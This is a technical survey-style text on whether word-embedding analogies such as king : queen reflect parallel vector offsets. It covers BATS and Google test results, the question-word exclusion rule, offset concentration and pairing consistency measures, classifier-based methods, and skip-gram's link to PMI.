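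The table also shows that a method can score well without relying on direction. 3CosMul never computes a point b − a + a\*, so its 68.2% reflects similarities between words. In the same sparse vectors, PairDirection, which uses direction alone, finds almost no correct answers. But on SemEval, where the program only ranks given pairs, PairDirection does just as well with sparse vectors as with word2vec. The sparse vectors therefore contain some information about direction, but not enough to pick one word out of 189,533.

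3CosMul depends less on the exclusion rule than 3CosAdd does. With the illustrative cosines from the first table, converted to the 0-to-1 scale, "king" scores 0.92 and "queen" 0.93, so "queen" wins even when "king" is allowed as an answer. On the Google test set, Nissim and colleagues found that removing the rule lowered 3CosMul's accuracy from 75% to 47% and 3CosAdd's from 74% to 21%.

### Accuracy falls with distance

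If 3CosAdd rarely moves far from b, it should do well mainly when b\* is close to b. To test this, Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by within-pair similarity, the cosine between b and b\*. The table shows 3CosAdd's accuracy in percent for some of the similarity ranges, with the question words excluded.

| Cosine of b and b\* | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
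| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5 | 83.5 |

More than half of the BATS questions have a within-pair similarity below 0.5, where the method mostly fails. The pattern also fits the differences between types of relation. With GloVe vectors, accuracy was 0.59 for inflections (follow : followed), 0.26 for encyclopedic relations (Athens : Greece) and 0.08 for derivations (govern : government). The paper's main text prints these proportions with a percent sign, but the appendix gives them as 59.5%, 26.3% and 8.2%. Rogers and colleagues suggest that derived words are harder because a suffix or prefix often changes the part of speech, and therefore which words appear nearby.

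These figures don't show whether distance itself causes the failures. Inflected forms are close together, but they may also have more regular offsets than other pairs, and sorting pairs by distance doesn't separate the two explanations.

Another of their experiments kept the distance between b and b\* fixed by always using "marry" and "remarry". They asked for the counterpart of "marry" ten times, each time with a different example of the prefix "re-". Only apply : reapply gave "remarry". Appear : reappear gave "marries", discover : rediscover gave "marrying", and acquire : reacquire gave "fiancée". Since only the example pair changed, the ten offsets must differ enough to lead to different words. Some of the misses were narrow, though. With engage : reengage, "eloped" scored 0.52 and "remarry" scored 0.51.

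LRCos, which Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka introduced in 2016, learns from many pairs at once. To find the counterpart of "king", it trains a logistic regression to distinguish words such as "sister", "wife" and "woman" from random words, then looks for a word that is close to "king" and belongs to the same class as those words. In the tests by Rogers and colleagues, LRCos answered 44.3% of BATS questions correctly with the exclusion rule and 44.7% without it, compared with 26.1% and 6.0% for 3CosAdd. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so this result supports the view that the class can be read out linearly even where the offset from a single pair fails. LRCos also does worse as b\* gets further from b, and it needs dozens of labelled examples where 3CosAdd needs one.

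### Don't people rule out the question words too?

One defence of excluding the question's own words is that people do it too. Nobody who understands the question would answer "man is to woman as king is to king". Every question in the Google test set has four different words, so a program that excludes the three it is given is only using a fact about the task.

Linzen accepts that anyone with a reasonable understanding of the task would probably exclude the question's own words, and that doing so makes a program better at analogies. He objects to what the score is taken as evidence for, since the rule was written into the search by the programmer and isn't a property of the vectors. The rule is harmless if the aim is to build a program that solves analogies. But Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used the scores to argue that a relation corresponds to a constant offset, and a correct answer that depends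 on the rule is weaker evidence for that. This seems right to us about the raw scores, though the baselines show that the scores are still some evidence, because the example pair usually adds something that closeness to b can't explain.

The defence also fails for questions whose correct answer is one of the excluded words, and BATS contains some of these. Snow and sugar are both white, so the answer to snow : white :: sugar : ? is "white", which the program is not allowed to return. Nissim and colleagues add words with two uses, such as "split", which is its own past tense, and "Singapore", which is both a country and its capital. In the well-known gender analogies, the rule also prevents a program from answering that man is to doctor as woman is to "doctor".

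## How far does the result depend on which word pairs are tested?

Papers usually quote accuracy on the Google test set as an average over 14 categories that differ greatly in size and difficulty. World capitals make up 4,524 of the 19,544 questions, while the family category, which includes king : queen, has 506. Another 506 questions cover common capitals, so the relation between countries and their capitals accounts for over a quarter of the test and 57% of its semantic questions. With Google's released vectors, Church got 79% of the world capitals right and 85% of the family questions, but only 43% of opposites formed with a prefix (sure : unsure) and 35% of currencies (Vietnam : dong).

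The large categories tend to be easier, which raises the average accuracy across all questions. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) reported that accuracy with their GloVe vectors was 79.6% across all questions, but 67.8% when every category counted equally. With skip-gram vectors, the figures were 75.1% and 66.6%.

Church also tried the Google vectors on 190 questions adapted from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, such as audacious : boldness :: sanctimonious : hypocrisy. The program answered 1% correctly. It does far better on the Google test set, although both tests require it to search the whole vocabulary for the last word. The 1% isn't comparable with a student's score, because students choose among five pairs.

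### A more balanced test

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka built BATS to give different kinds of relation equal weight (*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, 2016). It has ten relations of each of four types: inflections, derivations (words formed with a prefix or suffix), lexical relations such as synonyms, and encyclopedic relations such as capitals.

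For inflections and derivations, BATS leaves out words that the lexical database WordNet lists under more than one part of speech. This excludes pairs like walk : walks, which could be verbs or nouns. BATS keeps ambiguous words in the semantic relations because common nouns like "dog" and "cat" are also verbs, and removing such words would have left mostly rare ones like "aardvark". BATS also accepts several answers where WordNet supplies them, so both "mammal" and "canine" are correct as the broader term for "dog".

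Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe vectors on 5 billion words, using the settings from the original GloVe paper. These vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly smaller drop, from 75% to below 30%, because its 75% is the score that GloVe's developers reported for their own vectors.

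Vectors made by compressing co-occurrence counts did even worse, with 22.1% accuracy at best, but the same relations were easy or hard for them as for GloVe, so the pattern is not specific to GloVe. Here is the accuracy of the count-based vectors on some of the relations, in percent.

| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens : Greece | 77 |
| Regular plural | student : students | 71 |
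| Comparative | strong : stronger | 61 |
| Binary antonyms | up : down | 33 |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25 |
| Gradable antonyms | clean : dirty | 19 |
| Exact synonyms | sofa : couch | 16 |
| Whole and part | car : engine | 3 |
| Member and group | player : team | 0 |
| Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0 |

3CosAdd may have scored low because it relies on a single example pair, which may be a bad one. "Queen" is also the name of a rock band, so it appears in many contexts where "king" does not. Drozd and colleagues therefore compared 3CosAdd with two methods that learn from 48 pairs at once. One adds the average offset of those pairs, and the other is LRCos, the classifier method described earlier. The table shows their results with skip-gram vectors, in percent.

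| Type of relation | 3CosAdd | Average offset | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Derivations | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Lexical | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |

Averaging adds about eight or nine points for inflections and encyclopedic relations but only half a point for lexical ones, which suggests that most lexical relations have little shared offset. For derivations, a linear classifier can recognise the class of words ending in "-ness", but adding the average offset to an adjective seldom gives the right word in that class. Linear readout works better than parallel offsets here too, though with GloVe vectors LRCos raised the score for derivations only from 10.2% to 17.0%.

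### Different pairs for the same relation

The choice of pairs matters even within one relation. *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality* (Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov, 2017) combined the Google, MSR, SemEval and BATS questions into 147 categories and ran 3CosAdd on all of them with the same word2vec vectors. It scored each question by the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, so a correct answer ranked second scored 1/2.

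On this measure, male and female pairs averaged 0.93 in the Google set but 0.56 in BATS. Comparatives averaged 0.90 in the Google set, 0.66 in the MSR set and 0.57 in BATS. Capitals scored above 0.9 in both the Google set and BATS. Finley and colleagues point out that the higher-scoring Google versions of the gender and comparative categories use fewer different words. A result from a short list of familiar pairs may therefore not hold for the relation as a whole.

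They then subtracted a baseline, the score the answer would get from its similarity to b or a\* alone, whichever ranked it higher. The remaining gain measures how much the arithmetic contributes. It averaged 0.42 for relations involving named entities, such as countries and capitals, 0.35 for inflections and 0.11 for derivations. For the other 95 categories, which concern the meanings of ordinary words, the average gain was zero. The only clear exception among them was male and female, with gains of 0.32 in the Google set and 0.24 in BATS. This relation includes king and queen, the standard illustration of how word vectors represent meaning.

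Finley and colleagues suggest that an offset works well when only a small set of context words distinguishes the two members of a pair. Gender has regular effects on nearby pronouns in English, and inflections have regular effects on grammar. A name like "Amsterdam" refers to one thing, so its contexts are less varied than those of "dog". Derivations are less regular. For example, "recruitment" is the act of recruiting, but "government" usually means a body that governs. This explanation fits the results, but Finley and colleagues proposed it after seeing those results and did not count the distinguishing context words.

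### Relations with no single difference

For some relations, simple algebra rules out a constant offset. Suppose that a relation has exactly the offset r, so that b\* = b + r for every pair. Plums and peaches are both fruit, which gives

plum + r = fruit and peach + r = fruit, so plum = peach.

A many-to-one relation can thus have an exact constant offset only if all the words on the "many" side have the same vector. Symmetric relations are worse off. If "couch" is a synonym of "sofa", then "sofa" is a synonym of "couch", so

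couch = sofa + r and sofa = couch + r, which gives r = 0.

For synonyms, a zero offset just means that the two words should be close together, and 3CosAdd can't use closeness to tell a synonym from any other near neighbour. For antonyms, it would mean that "up" and "down" have the same vector.

Real offsets only need to be similar enough for the search to succeed, so these arguments don't settle how well the method will do. Several American cities lie in the same state, yet Church got 71% right when the answer was the state. (Accuracy on these pairs fell steeply when Linzen reversed the questions and asked for the city.)

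A single relation can also cover several kinds of difference. "Clean" and "dirty" are opposites, as are "up" and "down", but the first pair differs in cleanliness and the second in direction. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, cite earlier research that sorted antonyms into classes such as quality, time and distance. Within about two-thirds of the classes, the offsets were significantly more alike than random ones.

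Vylomova and colleagues looked for shared offsets without any analogy questions, so neither the search nor the exclusion rule could affect the result. They calculated the offsets of 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations and had an algorithm group similar offsets, without giving it the relations. They then measured how widely each relation's pairs spread across the groups. A score of 0 means that all of them landed in one group. With word2vec vectors, the results included these:

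| Relation | Example | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person verb | accept : accepts | 0.05 |
| Plural noun | year : years | 0.07 |
| Past tense | know : knew | 0.09 |
| Prefix "re-" | vote : revote | 0.32 |
| Whole and part | airplane : cockpit | 0.40 |
| General and specific | animal : dog | 0.44 |
| Cause or purpose | cook : eat | 0.47 |

About 90% of the third-person verb pairs were in a single group. The exceptions included run : runs and study : studies, which can also be nouns. BATS is meant to avoid this kind of ambiguity. Whole-part pairs split by topic, with separate groups for weapons, dwellings and vehicles. The offset from a vehicle to its part therefore reflects the topic as well as the relation.

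When Vylomova and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on labelled offsets, it told nine relations apart almost perfectly. For whole and part, its F-score, which combines the share of true pairs found with the share of its labels that are correct, was 0.97 out of 1. But every pair in this test belonged to one of the nine relations. They next trained a separate classifier for each relation and added random word pairs to the test. Only 13% of the pairs that the whole-and-part classifier accepted were correct. The past-tense classifier accepted "turn" and "took", which have the right tenses but are different verbs.

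Training on reversed and mismatched pairs as counterexamples raised the 13% to 95% but lowered the share of true pairs found from 96% to 84%. Offsets evidently contain a good deal of information about relations that 3CosAdd handles badly. But the classifiers in the tests with random pairs were non-linear, so their success doesn't show that the pairs share a direction.

### More than one right answer

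Scores could also be low because the test rejects sensible answers. *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* gives the example flu : nausea :: fever : ?, where "cough" and "light-headedness" are both reasonable. The example pair can be too vague to identify a single answer. In apricot : stone :: trumpet : ?, the answer could be "mouthpiece" or "valves". Pairs that share one relation may differ in others. Brother : sister and husband : wife both pair a male word with a female one, but only husband and wife are married.

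To see how much this matters, the researchers built a test from a medical database, with 25 relations and 50 entries for each. About a quarter of its 61,250 questions have several valid answers. Average accuracy was between 10% and 12%, and accepting every valid answer instead of just one raised it by at most about a percentage point. Accuracy exceeded 50% for some relations, such as a drug and its salt form, but was below 5% for others, including anatomical parts. Even the relation between a gene and the protein it encodes, which is almost one-to-one, did poorly. The single-answer rule is a real flaw, but it explains little of the failure here. (Averaging word vectors to represent phrases probably lowers the scores too.)

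Schluter offers a more general reason why a one-to-one relation may lack parallel offsets. Putting similar words close together doesn't determine how they line up with other words. Suppose "Frenchman", "Spaniard" and "Dane" form one cluster, and "French", "Spanish" and "Danish" another. Swapping the vectors of "Spaniard" and "Dane" leaves the average similarity within each cluster unchanged, because each cluster still contains the same vectors. But an analogy that led from "Danish" to "Dane" now leads to "Spaniard".

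Schluter's conclusion that analogies arise more or less by chance seems too strong to us. The swap gives "Dane" a vector suited to contexts about Spain, and training would tend to undo this because it fits each word to its own neighbours. Chance also can't explain a score of 79% on world capitals. The argument does show that good similarity scores are not evidence of parallel offsets.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a popular kind of illustration. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues plotted countries and capitals in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The lines joining countries to their capitals were nearly parallel. Schluter warns that applying this method to just two groups of words will readily produce such a picture if each group forms a cluster. Lines from one compact cluster to another are roughly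 parallel even if they join countries to the wrong capitals.

### Where human judgements differ

Peterson and colleagues tested whether offsets match people's judgments of which relations are alike. People rated how similar the relationships in two word pairs were on a scale from 1 to 7. The 6,200 comparisons covered ten types of relation from the SemEval dataset. The researchers correlated the average ratings with the cosine similarity between the two pairs' offsets.

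The match was best for relations such as farmer : tractor, where someone uses a tool. Cosine similarity failed completely for synonyms (car : auto), contrasts (old : young) and pairs like harmony : discordant, where the second word names a quality that the first lacks. Measuring the distance between the offsets, which also reflects their lengths, gave better results for the last two, though still worse than for most other relations. Disagreement among the raters didn't explain the differences between relations.

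In other experiments, people's ratings of how similar two word pairs were sometimes depended on which pair came first. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, so no choice of word vectors can reproduce this effect if each word has only one vector. When people saw angry : smile before exhausted : run, they rated the similarity at 4.76 on average, compared with 2.36 in the reverse order. When angry : smile came first, they may have noticed that anger puts people off smiling, just as exhaustion puts them off running. When exhausted : run came first, they may have thought of running as a cause of exhaustion, a relation that doesn't fit the other pair because smiling doesn't cause anger. Order made a statistically significant difference in 75 of 500 comparisons, while about 25 would be expected by chance. Most comparisons showed no clear sign of asymmetry.

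Similarity between offsets also has to be roughly transitive, because two offsets that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. People rated nurse : patient and mother : baby as a good analogy (5.55), and mother : baby and frog : tadpole as a better one (6.35), but gave nurse : patient and frog : tadpole only 2.45. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these ratings are 0.76, 0.89 and 0.24. If similarity falls off exponentially with distance, as a standard psychological model assumes, the last figure should be at least 0.76 × 0.89 = 0.68. Nine of the 12 sets of pairs violated this limit significantly, though the researchers had chosen the sets because they expected violations.

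This is probably because a mother is both a baby's caregiver and its parent. Each comparison uses a different one of these relations, but a single offset between "mother" and "baby" has to represent both. Peterson and colleagues suggest that the parallelogram model might work better with vectors that change with context.

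## With the test's faults removed, do related pairs still share a direction?

The critiques described so far make a high 3CosAdd score poor evidence for shared offsets, but they don't show that related pairs lack them. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar worked out what the score measures, then compared the offsets of related pairs without searching for an answer word.

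### Three parts of one score

Write o_a for the offset a\* − a and o_b for b\* − b. 3CosAdd compares the point b + o_a with every candidate. For the correct answer, leaving aside the division by length, the score is

(b + o_a) · b\* = b · b\* + o_a · b\*

Because b\* is b + o_b, the last term splits again:

(b + o_a) · b\* = b · b\* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The first term is the within-pair similarity. The second measures how well the two offsets agree, and is the only term relevant to whether the pairs share a direction. The third doesn't involve b\* at all. With the king and queen cosines used earlier, the sum is 0.65 + 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.80, so agreement between the offsets accounts for less than a third of the score.

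b\* scores higher than b only if this agreement exceeds 1 − cos(b, b\*). In the earlier comparison of "king" and "queen", the agreement was only 0.25, below the required 0.35. In the literal test, the agreement must therefore outweigh the whole difference between b and b\*, including any part unrelated to the relation.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar averaged each term over the questions in each of the 40 BATS relations, using Google's word2vec vectors. The within-pair term was large, and the offset term was almost always smaller but positive for every relation.

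They also reject a common explanation, suggested by Rogers and colleagues, that the search returns b because the offset is too short to carry b to another word. Offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. In the king example, where every vector has length one, adding woman − man moves the point by 0.69. The search still returns "king" because the point has moved into a region with no words nearby.

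### Do the offsets point the same way?

The first of their two measures is the offset concentration score. It scales each of a relation's N offsets to length one and averages the dot products between them:

OCS = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) o_i · o_j

A score of 1 means all the offsets are parallel. The three gender offsets in the earlier toy table, (2, 0), (2, 4) and (2, −4), have pairwise cosines of 0.45, 0.45 and −0.6, which gives a concentration of only 0.10.

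Real relations should score well below 1, since a perfect score would require France and Paris, and likewise China and Beijing, to differ in exactly one respect. A relation can also score well above 0 for the wrong reason, which is a harder problem. Here are two invented maps of the same four words.

| Word | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| China | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
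| Paris | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| Beijing | (10, −1) | (10, 1) |

In map A, the offsets from France to Paris and from China to Beijing are both (10, 0), so their cosine is 1. In map B, they are (10, −2) and (10, 2), with a cosine of 0.92. Concentration is high in both maps because the countries are on the left and the capitals on the right. But in map B, a step of (10, 0) leads from France to Beijing. A classifier could still tell from the vectors in map B that Paris and Beijing are capitals, but the common direction doesn't lead from a country to its own capital. To encode "capital of", the common direction must lead from France to Paris, or at least pass closer to Paris than to other capitals.

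### True pairs against shuffled pairs

The second measure, the pairing consistency score, tests for this. A relation with 50 pairs, such as countries and capitals, has 50 offsets, and comparing every two of them gives 1,225 cosines. Shuffling the capitals so that no country keeps its own creates 50 false pairs, which give another 1,225 cosines. Both sets use the same words, so any gap between the country cluster and the capital cluster affects both.

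The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs is higher than a randomly chosen one from the shuffled pairs. A score of 1 means every true-pair cosine is higher than every shuffled-pair cosine, and 0.5 means neither group tends to be higher. Map A scores 1, and map B scores 0 because its shuffled pairs are more parallel than its true pairs. For real data, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar averaged the AUC over 50 shuffles.

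Closeness alone can't produce a high pairing consistency score. If every plural were near its singular but in a random direction from it, the true offsets would be no more parallel than the shuffled ones. Closeness does raise the score when a common direction exists, because the offset between two words that differ in little else is mostly in that direction. The relations with the closest pairs tended to have the highest scores.

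To check the measures, the researchers built artificial relations that couldn't encode anything. They did this by randomly re-pairing the words of a real relation, joining classes from different relations (such as singular nouns and past-tense verbs), or replacing the starting words with random ones. The table gives offset concentration for word2vec.

| Pairs | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexical |
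|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Same words, re-paired | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Mismatched classes | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Random starting words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |

For encyclopedic relations, re-pairing the words lowers concentration only from 0.198 to 0.170. Random starting words give 0.204, slightly more than the true pairs, but when both words in every pair are random, concentration is zero. Most of the apparent agreement between these offsets therefore comes from the second words clustering together. Inflections are the clearest exception, with true pairs scoring far above all the artificial ones. Pairing consistency stays between 0.499 and 0.501 for every artificial set, as expected.

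### Which relations pass?

The real relations all scored above 0.5 on average, though some only slightly. The table shows pairing consistency for six sets of vectors. Numberbatch and dict2vec add information from outside the training text, such as dictionary entries. The last two rows use the fixed token vectors that the transformers BERT and GPT-2 start from.

| Vectors | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexical |
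|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| dict2vec | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.534 |
| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

Inflected pairs, such as follow and followed, share a direction that neither closeness nor clustering can explain. Derived pairs share one to a lesser degree. Lexical relations such as synonyms and parts score 0.54, which means that the true pairs score higher in 54% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Each figure averages up to ten relations, so a single relation, such as capitals, may score much higher than the average.

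Pairing consistency also gives different rankings from 3CosAdd accuracy. On inflections, 3CosAdd accuracy is 36.0% with Numberbatch and 68.6% with word2vec, yet Numberbatch has the higher pairing consistency. With GloVe, 3CosAdd accuracy is higher for encyclopedic relations than for derivations (28.1% against 16.7%), but pairing consistency is higher for derivations. The researchers think clustering probably inflated the encyclopedic accuracy.

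Offsets with a pairing consistency of 0.85 can still be far from parallel, unlike the "constant vector offsets" described in 2013. The corresponding concentration is 0.295, the cosine of about 73 degrees. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the parallelism as weak, with offsets closer to perpendicular than to parallel but more alike than those of unmatched pairs.

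Later results with newly trained vectors were similar. Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, trained skip-gram and GloVe on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia and got average pairing consistencies of 0.675 and 0.667 on BATS, compared with averages of 0.66 and 0.69 for the word2vec and GloVe rows above. They treat an analogy as a pair of parallel lines, which is a weaker condition than a parallelogram because the lines can differ in length.

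### What averaging brings out

As the toy example showed, averaging offsets can cancel what is peculiar to each pair. *Analogies minus analogy test* gives a formula for the effect. The mean cosine between the individual offsets and their average direction is

√(1/N + (N − 1)/N · OCS)

With 50 pairs and a concentration of 0.295, an offset's typical agreement with the average offset is 0.56, almost twice the typical agreement between two single offsets. Some of this increase occurs because each offset is included in the average it is compared with. With 50 unrelated offsets and a concentration of zero, the agreement would still be 0.14.

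This helps explain why the averaged offset did better than a single pair in the tests by Drozd and colleagues. Their classifier method, LRCos, scores each candidate without using offsets. The score is the candidate's estimated probability of belonging to the answer class, such as capitals, multiplied by its cosine similarity to b, and LRCos returns the word with the highest score.

On BATS, LRCos was well ahead with skip-gram vectors. On the Google test set, the result depends more on which vectors are used. These accuracies are percentages, with all 14 categories weighted equally.

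| Vectors | 3CosAdd | Average offset | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 66.6 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| GloVe | 67.8 | 74.2 | 70.9 |
| Compressed counts | 49.4 | 54.0 | 72.6 |

With skip-gram and GloVe, the average offset does as well as the classifier or better. With compressed co-occurrence counts, averaging adds less than five points, while the classifier adds 23, so those vectors contained information that a linear classifier could use and an offset couldn't. Vectors of the same kind built from Russian text show an even larger gap on noun cases, with 18.0% for 3CosAdd, 19.2% for the average offset and 43.1% for LRCos. A low 3CosAdd score is therefore weak evidence that a relation is missing from the vectors.

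In 2025, Mahajan and colleagues found the same order on BATS with the question words excluded. For word2vec, accuracy was 32.3% with 3CosAdd, 38.6% with the average offset and 46.1% with LRCos. For GloVe, the accuracies were 34.8%, 42.9% and 48.8%, respectively.

LRCos's mistakes reflect its two parts. Asked for the counterpart of "happen" after examples like ask : asks, it returned "realizes", which has the right ending but is the wrong verb. Many wrong answers scored only slightly higher than the right one. For Johnny Depp's occupation, "screenwriter" scored 0.36 and "actor" 0.35. The method also needs the answers to form a recognisable class, as capitals do. In synonym pairs such as car : automobile and loyal : faithful, the answers have little in common with each other.

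Neither method learns anything from which words belong together. This is obvious for the classifier, which sees only a list of capitals and a list of other words. It is also true of the average offset, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

(1/N) Σ (b\*_i − b_i) = (average capital) − (average country)

Pairing France with Beijing and China with Paris would leave the average offset between countries and capitals unchanged. So a high score for the average offset shows that the two classes differ by a useful direction, but to choose the right capital for France, the method still relies on France being closer to Paris than to other capitals.

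### A direction from a separating hyperplane

Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, took a direction from a classifier and used it as an offset. Across 19 published sets of word vectors, they found mean cosines between BATS offsets of only 0.05 to 0.11. (These are lower than the concentrations above, perhaps because Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar kept only the first answer for each word, while Kennedy and colleagues worked with all of them.)

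Their method, SVMCos, uses a linear support vector machine to separate the source words (countries) from the target words (capitals) with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. The boundary is placed to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes, though a few words may fall on the wrong side. The direction perpendicular to the boundary becomes the relation's direction. To answer a question, the program moves from b along this direction by a distance set at the 25th percentile of the training pairs' offsets. It then ranks the words near that point by cosine, weighted by the same class probability that LRCos uses.

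The researchers tested each of the 50 pairs after training on the other 49, and didn't exclude any words. Since BATS often lists several answers, they used an F1 score, which combines how many of the correct answers a method finds with how highly it ranks them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and isn't comparable with the accuracies above. The last two columns give the results without the class probability, when LRCos only searches for the nearest neighbour of b.

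| Vectors | Average offset | LRCos | SVMCos | Nearest neighbour | SVMCos, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| GloVe (web text) | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| fastText (web text) | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

SVMCos had the highest score on all 19 sets. The last column shows that moving along one fixed direction does far better than staying at b, even when b is allowed as an answer. The direction also works better than the average offset.

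Yet the computed points were further from the correct words than b was, though at a smaller angle to them. If b is at (1, 0) and b\* is at (0.6, 0.8), for example, adding (0, 2) to b gives (1, 2), which increases the distance to b\* from 0.89 to 1.26 but raises the cosine from 0.6 to 0.98. The computed points also had lower cosines with the wrong words around them. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds by finding directions that separate the target words from their neighbours, rather than by reproducing the true offsets.

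### Why separating two classes proves less

Parallel offsets determine where each capital lies relative to its own country, while a separating boundary determines only which side each word is on. In map B, a vertical line halfway across separates countries from capitals perfectly, but the direction perpendicular to it leads from France to Beijing rather than Paris. In the toy table of gendered words, one coordinate separated male from female words even though two of the offsets were 127 degrees apart.

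Separation is also easy in a space with many dimensions. Unless the points line up in some special way, a hyperplane in 300 dimensions can split any 301 points into any two groups. Fifty countries and fifty capitals make 100 points, so a classifier could separate them perfectly even if every vector were random. Only its performance on words left out of training is evidence about the vectors, and LRCos and SVMCos both perform well on those words.

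Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) ran a more recent linear test in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*. They extended BATS to at least 100 pairs per relation and joined the two vectors of each pair into one long vector. For each relation, they looked for a matrix that maps every related pair to zero and keeps every unrelated pair at least a distance of 1 from zero. The error measures how far the related pairs end up from zero. It was exactly zero for inflections and derivations, and with GloVe it averaged 0.47 for encyclopedic relations and 0.92 for lexical ones. They interpreted the zero errors as near-perfect linear encoding.

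The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. With GloVe, each joined vector has 600 numbers, and the derivations have between 101 and 202 related pairs. At least 398 dimensions are therefore perpendicular to all the related pairs, and a matrix that uses only those dimensions automatically sends every related pair to zero. For a one-to-one relation, the mismatched pairs almost always have components in those dimensions, so scaling up the matrix keeps them away from zero. A shuffled list that matched, for example, "student" with "wives" would therefore pass too.

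Relations with several answers run into the opposite problem. If bananas can be yellow or green and grass is green, the joined vectors satisfy

(grass, green) + (banana, yellow) − (banana, green) = (grass, yellow)

Any matrix that sends the three true pairs to zero also sends grass : yellow to zero, whatever the word vectors are. Some of the higher error for encyclopedic and lexical relations therefore comes from the lists of pairs.

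## Why would training on word co-occurrence produce parallel offsets?

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other, so the reason the offsets of inflected pairs point in similar directions must lie in those co-occurrence counts and in how training uses them.

### Where the dot products settle

The entries of Levy and Goldberg's sparse vectors came from pointwise mutual information (PMI), whose formula is

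PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

Suppose a text contains a million pairs of a word and a neighbour. "Queen" is the word in 1,000 of them and "she" is the neighbour in 20,000, so we would expect 20 pairs of "queen" and "she" by chance. If the text has 80, their PMI is log(80/20) = log 4, or about 1.39.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), showed that skip-gram's training pushes its dot products towards these values. For every real pair, training also draws k random neighbours and labels them false. With k = 5, the 1,000 occurrences of "queen" bring 5,000 random neighbours, and about 100 of these are "she", because "she" makes up 2% of all neighbours. The model therefore sees "queen" with "she" 180 times, 80 of them real, and its best estimate that such a pair is real is 80/180. The logistic function gives this value when the dot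 product is log(80/100) = −0.22, which equals log 4 − log 5. In general, the best value is

*w* · *c* = PMI(w, c) − log k

The PMI values form a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Training approximates this table by multiplying two much smaller ones, the target vectors and the neighbour vectors. This is called matrix factorisation, and it is implicit here because the program never computes the PMI table.

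The derivation assumes that every dot product can reach its best value independently of the others, but trained vectors have too few numbers for that. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words gives about 36 billion dot products, but each word had at most 1,000 numbers. With k = 1, their word2vec vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 31.4% at 100 numbers per word and by 7.4% at 1,000. Fournier and Dunbar checked the relation another way, by computing word vectors from the PMI table with a linear formula. For the 10,000 most frequent words in their corpus, the computed vectors had an average correlation of 0.64 with the trained ones.

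Analogy accuracy also depends on which errors the compression makes. Skip-gram fits frequent pairs most accurately because they come up most often in training. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to compress a table, gives every cell the same weight. On the MSR grammar questions, accuracy was 44.8% with SVD vectors made from the positive PMI values and 59.0% with word2vec vectors.

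### From ratios to parallelograms

The usual explanation of parallel offsets starts from ratios of probabilities. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) compared the words that occur near "ice" with those that occur near "steam". A University of Illinois lecture slide reproduces their figures, given here per million neighbouring words. The ratios are calculated from the unrounded values.

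| Neighbour | Near "ice" | Near "steam" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 190 | 22 | 8.9 |
| gas | 66 | 780 | 0.085 |
| water | 3,000 | 2,200 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 17 | 18 | 0.96 |

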